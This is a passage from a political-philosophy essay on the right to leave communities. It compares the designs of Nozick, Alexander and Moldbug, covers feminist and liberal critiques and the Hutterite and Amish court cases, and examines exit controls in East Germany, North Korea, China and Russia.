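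The critic also asks who controls the army, and who chooses the teachers and writes the lessons. These more specific questions are harder to dismiss because they arise within the model. The islanders pay taxes to a government in which the essay gives them no say. Because the wizard leaves enforcement to UniGov instead of punishing aggressors himself, a defense of the design has to explain why UniGov's officials would keep using their power as he intended. The class for children can also only be as neutral as the people who write it.

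EverythingWrongWithSSC also predicts that the communities would splinter. Even strict people make exceptions for themselves, so anyone facing punishment would leave and found a new island, until most islands had one or two inhabitants. Alexander's rules address this, since UniGov gives ships only to groups that have gathered enough support. But a thief could still fly to the capital the next day, and Alexander, like Nozick, has no rule for people who leave to escape a fair punishment.

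### Moldbug's companies

Moldbug's *Patchwork* (2008) has no common authority above the communities to guarantee exit. It would divide the world into small sovereign states, called patches, and run each one as a company. According to the critical review *The Weaver Reads reviewed Patchwork by Mencius Moldbug*, investors who live elsewhere appoint a chief executive to govern the patch as a monarch, and the board can dismiss the executive at any time. Residents may leave at any time if another patch will take them, and the patch may expel them for contributing too little. Leaving is their main protection because they have no vote.

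Alexander explains the reasoning behind this design in *Moldbug Sold Out*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten. Moldbug thought elected rulers have to buy the support of the coalitions that put them in power, and that dictators such as Stalin and Mao resorted to terror because rivals threatened them. He thought a company that securely owned its state would have neither problem, and would want to run the state well because that would make it more valuable.

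Moldbug proposed to secure ownership with weapons that need an electronic key to fire. If soldiers rebelled, the chief executive could disable their guns. If the chief executive refused to step down, the board could use a higher-level key to disable the guns of anyone still loyal to him. Alexander suggests that the directors might live abroad, where the chief executive could not arrest them.

None of this would stop a patch from closing its border. The locked weapons protect the owners from the army and from their own chief executive, but they leave residents with almost no chance of resisting either. Residents have to rely on the owners' interest in profit.

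Suppose a patch has 1,000 residents and makes a profit of 10 a year from each, or 10,000 in total. If it built a wall, it could take 20 from each resident and spend 5 per head on guards, for a profit of 15,000. Closing the border would be profitable unless the owners lost more than 5,000 a year in other ways, for example because newcomers stayed away and trading partners became wary. A young patch with empty land could easily lose more than that. But suppose half the residents of an established patch are about to leave. With an open border its profit would fall to 5,000, so the wall would add 10,000 a year. Owners are therefore most tempted to trap residents when residents most want to leave. East Germany was in this position in 1961.

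A defender of Patchwork could reply that investors look decades ahead. A patch's share price would depend on its reputation, and few skilled people would settle in a place that might lock them in. Moldbug's account of terror supports this reply, since a secure owner has no rivals to fear and so no political reason to keep anyone from leaving. But security removes only the political motive for closing a border. Lords who bind labourers to the land do so because they want their labour, and they would still want it if they owned the land more securely. Some rulers also enjoy dominating people and will accept lower profits to do it.

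Ordinary companies treat customers tolerably without giving them a vote, but they operate under a state. Alexander points out that Apple's managers cannot keep the shareholders' profits because the United States government would stop them. The same government would stop a hotel from locking in its guests. Moldbug saw that a sovereign company has no such enforcer above it. He designed the board and the locked weapons to fill that gap, but they protect only the shareholders. A commenter on the Econlib blog post *Edward Stringham writes* (2009) argued that a private enforcer is at the mercy of whichever great power keeps order and provides defence. If such a power protects the residents of the patches, it is a guarantor, and Patchwork has become a version of Alexander's Archipelago. Without one, residents can leave only as long as the owners find it profitable to let them.

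### Who guards the exit, and why

| Design | Who guards exit | With what force | From what motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | A central authority whose form he leaves open | Enough to stop invasions and enforce departures | Not stated |
| Alexander's Archipelago | UniGov | An army that all communities support | Loyalty to the Archipelago |
| Moldbug's Patchwork | The owners of each patch | Weapons that only their keys unlock | Profit |

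Only Moldbug gives the authority a selfish reason to protect exit, but he assigns that task to the people who would gain most from closing the border. Nozick recognises that an authority strong enough to protect exit would itself need controls, but he sets the problem aside because he has nothing to add to the existing literature on federations and checks and balances. Alexander relies on pride. In what he calls his fantasy, the islanders love UniGov because it lets them stay different from one another.

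Self-interest might support this pride. A Christian island benefits from an authority that keeps atheists from interfering with it, and an atheist island benefits in the same way. If one island traps its members, the others lose nothing by helping to free them, and they have an interest in showing that the rules hold. An authority that depends on many communities could therefore be reliable against a single offender. It would be much less reliable if most of the islands began losing people at once and wanted to close their borders, because those islands supply the army.

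The guarantor's force is also a problem because an army that could open any closed island could close all of them, which is what Kukathas feared. Parents who keep a daughter from leaving might reasonably doubt that UniGov would burn their city to free her, since that would kill people who had never stopped anyone from leaving. A guarantor needs penalties mild enough that it would use them, and enough agents inside each community to find out who wants to leave. Those agents would make it more intrusive than either Nozick's minimal state or the small government Alexander has in mind, whether they were officials or, as some now propose, AI systems.

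### The advantages of size

Even a common authority that protected exit perfectly could not give a small community as many opportunities as a large one. Nozick mentions a case in which size alone would prevent any community from lasting. Suppose a community with *n* members has a total welfare of *n*², shared equally, so that each member receives *n*. Ten people who left a community of 1,000 to form their own would each go from receiving 1,000 to receiving 10. People would keep leaving every community for a larger one, so no size would be stable.

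Real gains from size are less steep, but still large enough to matter. A language or a technical standard is more useful the more people share it, and a big city offers more employers and more possible friends. A scientist who is fed up with universities can leave, but most of the colleagues, money and equipment stay behind, so voice may be worth more to that scientist than exit. In Nozick's example, a reform that raised everyone's share in the large community by 2 per cent would give each member an extra 20, twice the breakaway group's total per head. Gay couples who campaigned for marriage had a similar reason not to set up their own institution, because part of the value of marriage is that everyone recognises it.

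Size also affects how much pressure a departure creates. If one person resigns from a five-person firm, the firm may collapse, while that person may soon find other work. Someone who leaves a large state may lose a great deal, but their departure will barely affect the state. The threat of exit is therefore weakest against the biggest communities, unless many people leave together, as East Germans did.

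Supporters of an archipelago can reply that most of the benefits of a large society do not require everyone to live the same way. A common authority could maintain defence, money and technical standards across all the islands, while each island decided for itself about worship, marriage and diet. People who changed islands would then keep most of those benefits. Leaving one big institution for another is also much easier than starting from nothing. This is a good argument for a common authority above the islands, and it supports Nozick and Alexander over Moldbug and Kukathas. But some matters are hard to divide between the common authority and the islands, such as schooling, which teaches children both the common language and a way of life.

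The more the common authority provides, the harder it is to leave. Alexander's islanders can move freely between communities, but they can leave the Archipelago only for what he calls the barbaric outside world. The threat of departure therefore puts almost no pressure on UniGov. Its subjects would need voice to restrain it, and they have none in his essay.

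## The view that leaving takes means and staying takes rights

A guarantor can open a border, but many of the people who most need an exit right lack the schooling, money or confidence to set out. Several liberal and feminist critics agree that people should be free to leave, but argue that they also need the means to do so, and that those who stay need rights. Justifying either requirement may mean appealing to the shared values that supporters of an archipelago hoped to do without.

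### Those who need exit most

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected to Kukathas's account of women's freedom. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that in many cultural and religious groups, the members most likely to need to leave are also the least able to, and that these are often girls and women.

Her first reason is education. Many groups give girls less schooling than boys and teach them mainly to run a household. A woman who reads poorly and has never earned a wage will find it hard to learn about other places or to support herself there. Early marriage makes leaving even harder. A girl whose parents marry her off at fifteen may have two children by the age at which her brother first thinks of leaving, and the group's rules on divorce may let her husband keep the children. Okin also argued that girls in such groups learn to put other people's needs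 first and to see themselves as daughters, wives and mothers, so some never see leaving as an option. Others value a culture in which they are mistreated and would lose part of their identity by leaving.

In the simple model of the floor, a brother and sister with the same legal right to leave can have very different floors. Suppose life elsewhere would be worth 60 to the brother and leaving would subtract 20, so his floor is 40. His sister has had less schooling and could hope for a life worth 45 elsewhere. Leaving with two small children would subtract 40, so her floor is 5.

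Unequal exit can also produce unequal influence. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), Okin applied Hirschman's ideas to marriage, arguing that the partner who would lose less from a divorce gets more say in the marriage. Something similar may happen in a community, where elders who fear losing the young men have more reason to listen to them than to young women who cannot leave. A right to leave that mainly men can use may therefore widen the gap in influence between the men and women who stay.

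Fagan (2006), in *Challenging the Right of Exit ‘Remedy’*, criticizes theorists who otherwise disagree for assuming that everyone is about equally able to leave. One of them, Bhikhu Parekh, holds that a culture shapes its members' personalities and supplies the values they reason with. If he is right, people brought up in an oppressive culture have to judge it largely by its own standards, so exit is a weak protection where the culture's influence is strongest.

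Many women stay because they like their lives, and Kukathas doubts that a state would treat the others better than their families do. But the fact that few women leave a group does not show whether those who stay are content or trapped. If girls had the same schooling as boys and could refuse an early marriage, their decision to stay would be much better evidence of how they regarded the group.

Making it easier to leave would still not have satisfied Okin, because a woman would have to give up everyone she loves to be treated equally, and her brother would not.

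### Which costs a state may reduce

A government can provide some of what people need to leave a group, such as a school, but it cannot stop them from missing their families. The political theorist Brian Barry drew a similar distinction in *Culture and Equality* (2001), dividing the losses people face when they leave a group into three kinds.

| Cost | Where it comes from | Example | May a state reduce it? |
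|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | Losing membership itself | An excommunicated Catholic can no longer receive the sacraments | It has no means to |
| Associative | Other people's rightful choices about whom to see | Relatives stop inviting a leaver to dinner | It should not |
| External | Penalties that nobody has a right to impose | An employer dismisses a worker for changing religion | Yes |

Suppose a woman's outside option is worth 60. Leaving would subtract 10 for lost sacraments, 20 for lost company and 25 for punishment by her employer and landlord, who both belong to the group. That leaves her a floor of 5. If the state prevents the punishment, her floor rises to 30. The other 30 points of loss remain, and on Barry's view a liberal state should not intervene to reduce them.

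The division partly answers Kukathas's worry about an authority that measures everyone's losses. Barry's state would instead determine who caused a loss and whether they had a right to cause it. Kukathas's well-paid worker, for example, would lose a lot by resigning, but nobody has wronged her.

It is harder to tell associative costs from external ones. A baker who leaves his church may find that none of its members will buy his bread. Each customer is free to shop elsewhere, yet together they can ruin him. In *Thinking About Groups*, an essay on the political theorist Jacob Levy's work, Holbo (2017) imagines a more extreme case, in which all the white families in a town agree to shun its one black family and to ostracise any white person who breaks the agreement. Nobody will hire the family or sell them anything. Nobody uses force, and each refusal alone looks like ordinary freedom of association.

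A state that forbids such refusals by employers and shopkeepers treats them as external costs, so it must hold that some uses of free association are unjust. Barry could easily say this because he was defending a liberal state, but someone designing an archipelago has to explain why every island should accept his distinction between refusals that people are free to make and those that unjustly penalize someone for leaving.

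### Leaving a colony with nothing

Hutterites are a Christian people who live in farming colonies and own everything in common. When some members of a colony in Manitoba converted to the Radio Church of God, the colony expelled them. They sued for a share of its property, which they had helped to build up. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and refused them a share. The legal scholar Alvin Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* (2003) that a colony holds its property in trust for its members, so former members have no claim to it.

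Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon dissented, arguing that freedom of religion includes the freedom to abandon a religion, and that a church may not make rules that deprive its members of this freedom. He thought people were hardly free to convert if they would lose everything they had worked for by doing so. He also did not accept that the colony's farming was a religious activity just because the Hutterites regarded it as one.

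The converts were formally free to leave, since the colony wanted them gone. But Esau notes that Hutterites who leave or are expelled take nothing with them except whatever skills they have, unless the colony chooses to give them something. A member who has doubts at forty must therefore weigh them against starting again with no savings, no house and perhaps no work experience that outsiders recognise.

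The colony also had a serious argument against letting departing members take a share. Common ownership is part of the Hutterites' religion, and a member who can withdraw a share at will is in effect a private owner. A colony of 100 people might have land and equipment worth $10 million. If 30 of them left in one year with equal shares, the colony would have to find $3 million, probably by selling land that the other 70 need.

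A colony could also pay leavers something between a full share and nothing. Giving each of them $15,000 to cover the first months outside would cost the same colony $450,000. Pigeon's argument about the freedom to convert supports such a payment at least as well as an equal share, because the argument depends on what people need in order to leave. A claim based on years of labour would justify more, but it would also require a view about what members deserve, and the Hutterites reject the usual view.

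Rights inside the colony helped later leavers only a little. In 1992 the Supreme Court cancelled expulsions at another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because the colony had not given the members adequate notice that a meeting would consider expelling them. The colony then gave proper notice and expelled them again. A Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and gave them no share, although they had lived there all their lives.

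The outcome was different when a quarrel over leadership divided the roughly one hundred Manitoba colonies almost evenly into two groups. Rival factions went to court over the property of several colonies, and the leaders eventually agreed to divide that property in proportion to numbers. This shows that the Hutterites could accept some division of property when enough people were on the other side. It doesn't prove that colonies could afford to pay every person who left, since each faction could go on owning its part in common.

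### Two more years of school

The converts in Manitoba knew another religion and chose it, but children may lose the chance to make such a choice before anyone asks them. This issue underlay the U.S. Supreme Court case *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three Amish parents stopped sending their children, aged 14 and 15, after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each parent $5. The parents said that high school would endanger the children's salvation and their own, because it taught competition and worldly success and took teenagers away from the community at the age when they should be learning to farm, keep house and live by their faith.

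The Court sided with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six justices that the law severely burdened their religion and that one or two more years of school would achieve little, because the Amish trained their teenagers well in their own way. He relied on three centuries of Amish history and said that probably few other groups could make such a case. A family that rejected modern life for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would not have qualified.

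Wisconsin had argued that some Amish children would leave and be badly equipped for life. The Court called this highly speculative. It saw no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and it expected their practical skills and habits of hard work to be in demand anywhere. The Court pointed out that none of the county's Amish was unemployed or had taken public assistance, but this was weak evidence about those who leave, because it came from people who had stayed and had a community to employ them.

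*Wisconsin v. Yoder*, an encyclopedia article by Morgan (1986), reports that Justice Byron White joined the majority but pointed out that many Amish children left the community when they came of age and had to make their own way. White sided with the parents because the children had already had eight years of school. He wrote that the case would have been very different if the religion had forbidden all schooling.

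Justice William Douglas dissented in part in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* because the Court had weighed the parents' interests against the state's and left out the children's. According to Foster (2009), he insisted that children have constitutional interests of their own. Only one of the three children, Frieda Yoder, had testified, and she said her religion was her only reason for leaving school. Douglas accepted the result in her case but wanted the courts to hear the other two. The majority replied that the children were not parties to the case and that Wisconsin had never claimed their parents were keeping them out of school against their will.

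Douglas's proposal to ask the children would have helped, but not much. A fifteen-year-old who has known only Amish life may sincerely prefer it and still be unable to compare it with anything. The proposal would have protected only children who already disagreed with their parents and were willing to say so in front of them.

The ruling did not change formal exit, since an Amish adult may leave at any time. Its impact on effective exit depends on whether a young adult with eight years of school can support herself outside the community. That was more plausible in 1972, when at least six states required no more than an eighth-grade education, than it would be where most employers expected a high-school diploma.

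The U.S. Supreme Court's reasoning is also asymmetric. The Court refused to assume that the Amish could protect their faith by moving to a more tolerant state, and described the forced migration of religious minorities as an evil that the Constitution's religion clauses were meant to prevent. So it thought a right to move away was inadequate protection for a community that disliked the state's rules. Yet an Amish teenager who dislikes the community's rules, and has less money and no companions, has to rely on much the same right.

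A smaller demand might have been enough. Before the trial, the parents' lawyer proposed a plan that Pennsylvania already used, under which Amish teenagers spent three hours a week learning English, mathematics, health and social studies from an Amish teacher. Wisconsin's superintendent rejected it because it was not equivalent to ordinary schooling. But schooling does not have to match the majority's to make exit possible.

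### What a person must be able to do

Baccarini and Perhat set conditions close to Galston's, but they also require that a person have honest information about the alternatives, a basic understanding of her own situation and a realistic prospect of a decent life in at least one other place. They deny that what counts as a decent life depends only on culture. Following Barry, they point out that people everywhere have used pain, hunger, confinement and mutilation as punishments, which suggests that people everywhere regard these as bad.

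They support their argument for honest information with the example of Meghan, a judge who sentences someone after an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence from her. She does what she thinks is right, but in their view she has acted more on the agency's conscience than on her own. They infer that Fatima, the contented wife in Kukathas's example, may not be living by her own conscience either.

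The comparison only partly works. The agency deceived Meghan to control her verdict, whereas many parents who keep the outside world away from their daughter believe everything they tell her. Every upbringing also leaves things out. Meghan's case therefore gives a good reason to forbid lying about the alternatives, but a weaker reason to make communities teach children to question their way of life.

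Kukathas replies to the whole list that honouring freedom of conscience must include letting people reject it as a value, so a majority that thinks dissenters are in error may decline to help them leave. Baccarini and Perhat answer that this majority is claiming a say over other people's consciences. They add that if conscience entitles elders to withhold the skills a girl would need to leave, it is hard to see why it wouldn't also entitle them to lock her in. Kukathas could reply that everyone can recognise a locked door, but people will keep disagreeing about how much schooling is enough. That is a practical reason to prohibit only force, but relying on it means giving up the claim that only force can defeat an exit right.

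Hope and Ludlow (2025), whose sympathies are far more libertarian, give a similar list in *Farewell to Westphalia*. They want to replace nation states with communities organised on blockchains, which are shared digital records that no single party controls. They expect leaving to be easier than crossing the Berlin Wall, but recognise that a community could trap its members financially. Someone might hold all her savings in a local currency that is worthless elsewhere, or forfeit a pension after paying into it for a lifetime.

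Hope and Ludlow argue that members may give up many rights, but never the right to leave or the right to know about the outside world. A Puritan community may renounce music, but if its members could also renounce knowledge of other communities, they would lose any real chance of leaving. The right to know therefore follows from the right to exit. By the same reasoning, they conclude that even a voluntary slave would have to keep a basic education and enough resources to start again, perhaps as a deposit. This would hardly be slavery, whereas Nozick would let people sell themselves outright.

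This view does not require communities to describe the outside world fairly, because no neutral authority could decide what counts as fair. Elders may call the neighbouring city depraved as long as they let people see it for themselves. This avoids the main problem with the compulsory class in Alexander's archipelago, which is that somebody has to write the lessons.

Hope and Ludlow let each community decide when young people may explore other places, so a community could recognize a permanent right to leave but withhold it until age forty. A right that nobody can surrender also overrides some people's consciences. A monk may want an irrevocable vow because he expects to be tempted, much as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast. Refusing to enforce the vow takes something from him, though less than enforcing it would take from a monk who had changed his mind.

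### A say for those who stay

Money and schooling do little for someone who could leave but has good reasons to stay. The left-libertarian writer Kevin Carson, in *Exit and Voice* (2025), argues that such a person needs a say in how the place is run. Workplaces, local power grids and shared houses each need a single policy on some matters. If the people there have no vote, the owner decides and everyone else must obey or leave. He thinks that in a world of such places, anyone without the capital to found a community could choose only which private ruler to live under. Moldbug's Patchwork is one of the main proposals he criticizes.

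A choice of rulers can still be valuable. If a hundred landlords compete for tenants who can move easily, most of the tenants will probably live better than those of a single landlord who holds elections and ignores the results. But only some people can move easily. Suppose 400 of a community's 1,000 adults could leave easily and 600 could not. Competition gives the ruler a reason to please the 400, while the other 600 would have a majority in a vote. Voting is most useful to people who, like these 600, are numerous but cannot easily leave. It would not have saved the Hutterite converts, because most of their colony wanted them out. Exit is most useful to people who are outnumbered but able to move.

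Carson wants people to have both the means to leave and rights if they stay, with democratic decisions wherever a common policy is unavoidable. Requiring such decisions on every island would be more intrusive than any payment to leavers, because it would force an election on an abbey whose monks joined to obey an abbot. A narrower rule would require votes only where members lack effective exit. The abbey could then keep its abbot if it gave departing monks enough to live on, but a company town that held its workers' savings would have to give them a vote.

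### How short the list can be

The conditions for being free to leave now include schooling, money, information and sometimes votes. Supporters of an archipelago can object that each added condition depends on a contested view of what people need, and that an authority strong enough to impose them all would be an ordinary liberal state. They can avoid these problems only if the list stays short. One short list would include only what a person needs in order to leave.

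| Matter | Short list | Ordinary liberal state |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | Reading, arithmetic, a language outsiders speak and knowledge of other communities | A full curriculum to a common standard |
| Money | Enough to live on while starting again | Taxes and benefits throughout life |
| Children | No mutilation, and no marriage before adulthood | Wider protection of their welfare and opportunities |
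| Women and men | The same practical ability to leave | Equal rights in work, property and marriage |
| Government | Any form, if members can really leave | Elected |

The short list is not neutral, because it gives more weight to a person's own judgement about where to live than to the community's wish to keep her. But anyone who accepts an exit right has already accepted that priority, and the conditions mostly add detail to it. An elder who objects to paying leavers because it helps them leave is objecting to exit itself, and could not have joined the original agreement in good faith.

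They could go on adding it indefinitely, because nearly everything that is good for people also makes it easier to leave. Ten years of school help more than eight. Self-respect helps too, and if Okin is right about how girls lose it, protecting it would mean changing how families divide work and authority. Holbo describes this reasoning as ending in the view that groups within a liberal society should be liberal themselves, which he says would rule out even nunneries and girls' schools.

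The list of what each island must provide has to stop at some threshold, such as the ability to live tolerably in at least one community that would accept the person. Setting that threshold requires a judgement about what is tolerable, though not about the best way to live. The threshold would change with conditions outside the island. If other communities came to expect more education, every island would have to teach more, even if its own way of life had barely changed. Each island could provide less if there were a place that accepted newcomers with few skills and trained them.

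Holbo considers a sliding scale, on which a group may depart further from liberal norms the smaller and weaker it is. That makes sense for protecting outsiders, since a tiny sect cannot starve a family by refusing to trade with it. But it can give more latitude to groups whose members need more protection. Meliha's village may be very small, yet it is harder for her to leave than a large city would be.

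Baccarini and Perhat argue that even a short list needs somebody to enforce it, using the example of an archipelago that the philosopher Michael Otsuka proposed in 2003. Otsuka would allow theocracies and rigid hierarchies only if people joined them from a position of equal opportunity and even theocratic schools prepared children to choose another society and to leave without endangering their well-being. He admits that such schooling might threaten the survival of illiberal communities, and Baccarini and Perhat expect the communities' leaders to stop providing it for that reason. The leaders could do so out of loyalty to the community's beliefs rather than corruption. A central power would then have to compel them, and Baccarini and Perhat ask how the result would differ from a liberal state that lets associations live as they like within a framework of basic rights.

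Their own version of it would differ very little. It would let people live in a thoroughly illiberal community as long as everyone there had the ability to choose otherwise. But liberal states vary, and Barry's would leave communities much less room. In *Liberalism and Membership*, a 2002 review of Barry's book, Eric Mitnick explains that Barry wants the same laws for everyone, denies that justice requires religious exemptions, and would use democratic procedures to settle questions that universal principles cannot. Mitnick objects that this lets a majority decide matters at the core of a minority's life. Under Barry's scheme, the Amish could have asked Wisconsin's voters for an exemption, but justice would not have entitled them to one.

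An archipelago with a short list still differs from a state as long as each island decides everything not on the list. It would have inspectors, courts and a common fund, as a state does, but a vote across all the islands could not close the abbey or rewrite the Hutterites' rules on property.

Hope and Ludlow concede that their technology will work only if people's values support it, and the same is true of a written list. The list would face constant pressure to grow, because people elsewhere would want to add a condition after every scandal on an illiberal island. If a simple majority of all the islanders could add conditions, a series of reasonable additions might produce Barry's state within a generation. If every island had to agree, an island that mutilated its daughters could veto a rule against doing so. Requiring agreement from most of the islands, including most of the strictly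 religious ones, would avoid both results. It might allow a rule against cutting children but would almost certainly block one requiring convents to elect their abbesses.

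## Whether rulers can stop people from leaving

Schooling, savings and a vote do little for someone who cannot cross the border. East Germany (1961–1989) and North Korea (since 2020) both came close to sealing their borders without advanced AI. They relied on fences, guards and informants, at great expense. AI might make sealing a border much cheaper.

### East Germany

About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and August 1961, according to *Refugee Movement (1950–1963)*, a page in the online archive German History in Documents and Images. Departures peaked at around 330,000 in 1953, the year of a workers' uprising. Young people were the most likely to leave, and the government needed them most. The archive's *The Age Distribution of Refugees from the Soviet Occupation Zone* shows that in 1957 more than half of the 262,000 people who left were between 18 and 44,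 and only 5 per cent were 65 or older.

The Wall stopped most of this almost at once. The same archive's *Statistics on East German Resettlers, Refugees, and Escapees* records 21,356 departures in 1962. Only 5,761 of these people got through the border fortifications, and the rest left legally or by other routes, such as through third countries. The number who got through fell to 901 in 1970 and 160 in 1985. The yearly figures for people who got through from 1962 to 1988 add up to about 31,600, fewer than left in an average two-month period before the Wall.

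Estimates of the number of deaths vary depending on who is included. Most are fewer than 200 for the Berlin Wall and around 1,100 for the rest of the border between East and West Germany. The East German government played down the deaths at the Wall, while West German newspapers tended to exaggerate them.

East Germany never closed its border to everyone. After 1961 the government mainly let people of retirement age leave, because it no longer needed their work. It let 34,982 people resettle legally in 1984, up from 7,729 the year before. Between 1964 and 1989 it also released more than 31,000 political prisoners in return for ransoms from West Germany.

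East Germany's border fortifications were still standing in 1989 when people found a way round them through Hungary. Departures rose from 39,832 in 1988 to 343,854 in 1989. Hirschman (1993) argued that this flight and demonstrations in the major cities together brought down the regime, although people had previously experienced leaving and protesting mainly as alternatives. The two probably worked together in part because mass flight showed those who stayed how many others were unhappy, which is hard to find out in a police state. *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (Pfaff 2006) develops a theory of how leaving affects people's ability to act together, and tries to explain a collapse so fast that it surprised many specialists.

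East Germany's rulers had therefore depended on Hungary and other allied states to keep people in, even though their own border held. A ruler surrounded by communities that welcomed leavers would have no such help. Still, the arrangement lasted from when the Wall went up until it opened 28 years later, which is much of a person's adult life.

### North Korea after 2020

North Korean law treats leaving without permission as treachery, punishable by death, but many people left anyway. A record 2,914 reached South Korea in 2009, and about 1,000 a year did between 2012 and 2019, according to Unification Ministry figures in *Seoul opts to merge Hanawon resettlement centers*, a news report.

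They could do so partly because the border guards were poor and badly equipped. Human Rights Watch interviewed former traders, soldiers and officials, who described a system that ran on bribes. One woman who lived near the border until the late 2010s said the wire fences were so weak that a push could bring them down. A former soldier recalled that when his unit was ordered to build a cement wall but had too little cement, the men stood up pieces of tree trunk, painted them with watered-down cement and reported the job done.

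In early 2020 the government closed the border, citing the Covid-19 pandemic, and then fortified it. Human Rights Watch compared satellite images from before and after the pandemic began, covering 321 kilometres of the northern border, a little under a quarter of its length.

| | Before 2020 | By early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard posts | 38 | 6,506 |
| All guard posts, watchtowers and garrisons | 325 | 6,820 |
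| Fencing, counting every layer | About 260 km | 743 km |

By 2023 the six stretches had a guard post, watchtower or garrison for every 110 metres of fence. Human Rights Watch chose them for their population and trade, so they may not be typical, though it saw similar construction elsewhere.

In August 2020 North Korea's police announced a buffer zone one to two kilometres deep, in which guards were to shoot any person or wild animal on sight. According to news reports, 14 people were killed at the border between September 2020 and July 2022. The government also sent in more than 2,000 special forces soldiers, partly to stop the ordinary guards from taking bribes. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* recounts that people who escaped in 2014 and 2015 said the government was already publicly executing guards who had let people cross for money.

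North Korean arrivals in South Korea fell from 1,047 in 2019 to 229 in 2020 and 63 in 2021, then rose to 67 in 2022 and 196 in 2023. The Korea Times' *224 N. Korean defectors enter S. Korea in 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 total was slightly lower than the one for 2024. These figures overstate how many people still get out of North Korea. KEI's *North Korean Refugees Are Increasingly Finding Success in South Korea* reports that most recent arrivals left before the pandemic and lived elsewhere for years, mainly in China.

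The government's own fences and guns explain only part of the fall in arrivals. The pandemic made it hard for escapees to travel through other countries, and China put up fences and cameras on its side of the border and checked identities more strictly. But arrivals in 2025, long after most countries had lifted their pandemic rules, were still about a fifth of the 2019 figure. A poor government with a neighbour's help can therefore stop nearly everyone from leaving, using little more than wire, concrete and soldiers.

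Guarding the border takes many soldiers. Each guard post is a hut for one or two people. Keeping one guard in each of the 6,506 posts day and night, in three shifts, would take about 19,500 people, not counting those in watchtowers and garrisons. These posts cover less than a quarter of the border. Human Rights Watch does not report how many posts are in constant use, so the actual number of guards may be lower.

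Informers keep many people in North Korea from reaching the border fence. Residents need permits to travel between provinces, and the head of the neighbourhood unit has to approve applications for family visits. Since 2021 the government has paid cash for reports of "anti-socialist behaviour", and a 2020 law punishes people who fail to report certain offences involving foreign media. A former trader whose relative still lives near the border described "a general sense of terror much stronger than a bullet or a wire fence."

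Ordinary people bore most of the hardship. Smuggling had supplied much of the population with food and household goods, and the soldiers who stopped escapes also stopped that trade. Official imports in 2021 were 6 per cent of their 2011 level, although international sanctions had already reduced trade. Few rulers would accept poverty on this scale to keep their people in, which has limited how many countries close their borders to everyone.

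### Stopping only some people

Most governments that restrict exit now target particular people. Freedom House's *No Way In or Out* describes blanket bans on foreign travel as rare today. Its *Authoritarians Tighten Controls on Freedom of Movement* counts at least 55 governments that punish or intimidate perceived critics through measures such as banning them from travel, confiscating their passports, revoking their citizenship or refusing them consular services.

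China moved from a nearly complete ban on emigration to controls aimed at a small group. The working paper *In search of exits* (2025), which draws on archives and on interviews with emigrants, smugglers and officials, argues that China relaxed the ban only after it had built the bureaucracy and travel documents to stop that group more effectively, so a few people became much less free to leave even as most became freer.

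Bans on named people are worrying for anyone who hopes exit will put pressure on rulers. In the simple model of the floor, the young engineer's ability to leave also protected her grandmother, because the ruler had to keep the rules both women lived under tolerable to the engineer. A ruler who can ban the engineer from leaving no longer has to do that. The border can stay open to tourists, traders and the grandmother, so the country need not become poor.

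Landinfo's *Kina* (2025), a report by Norway's agency for information on refugees' home countries, describes how China restricts travel abroad. At least 18 laws allow exit bans, some in terms vague enough to cover almost anything, and officials can often impose a ban without going through a court. Employers can also collect workers' passports and threaten to dismiss anyone who travels abroad, even on holiday. They have done this to nurses, kindergarten staff and primary school teachers. One scholar told the New York Times that many restrictions probably come from low-level officials who see a ban as the safest way to avoid trouble.

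Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how many people exit bans affect. Landinfo reports that The Economist searched court decisions on a public Chinese website and found around 24,000 exit bans in 2023 and more than 54,000 in 2024. Nearly all arose from civil disputes, often over debts, so the count does not show how many people are barred from leaving for political reasons. Many bans never appear on the site, and a change in what the courts publish could explain some of the increase. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders estimates that at least tens of thousands of people are under bans at any one time. That estimate excludes restrictions on ethnic groups such as Uyghurs and Tibetans, which the group says affect millions.

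A Chinese regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 added new grounds for exit bans. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the authorities may bar citizens from leaving for six months to three years after they return from abroad if they broke the law there in a way that endangered national security and interests. The authorities may also bar people whose violations of export or technology rules could endanger China's industrial or technological security. They must explain a ban in writing, with exceptions such as when doing so might affect national security or a criminal investigation.

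Song and Guan (2026), lawyers who analysed the regulation for companies, point out that the technology ban has no fixed term. They also stress that it requires a violation, so a person's employer or profession is not enough to justify it, and they read the regulation as balancing openness with security. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) likewise lists protecting travellers' lawful rights among the regulation's aims. But Song and Guan advise companies to take particular care with researchers in fields such as AI, microchips and quantum technology. CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a Japanese briefing on the regulation, cites reports that in March 2026 the authorities had already forbidden the chief executive of the AI company Manus to leave China, in connection with its acquisition by the American company Meta. Like the engineer in the model, such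 people have skills that other countries want and the means to leave.

China also imposes exit bans on critics and their families. Amnesty International's *EU action needed to end China’s exit bans targeting human rights defenders* (2026) reports that the authorities stopped the lawyer Yu Wensheng, his wife and their son from leaving in June 2026, two months after he finished a prison sentence. The wife of the detained artist Gao Zhen cannot leave either, which has kept their seven-year-old son, a foreign national, in Beijing.

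Russia almost automatically bars men it wants to conscript from leaving. According to EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses*, a man may not leave the country from the day the authorities lodge his summons. If he fails to appear within 20 days of the date on it, he also may not drive, borrow money, or register a car or a home. In July 2025, The Moscow Times' *Russia Tightens Border Controls on Conscripted Men With Expanded FSB Powers* (2025) relayed a pro-Kremlin news channel's claim that the security services had gained direct access to the military's enlistment data. IStories' *Russia Implements First Travel Ban Due to Military Register* (2025) reported that in September border guards turned back a 28-year-old going on holiday, days after he received a notice to attend a medical examination in October.

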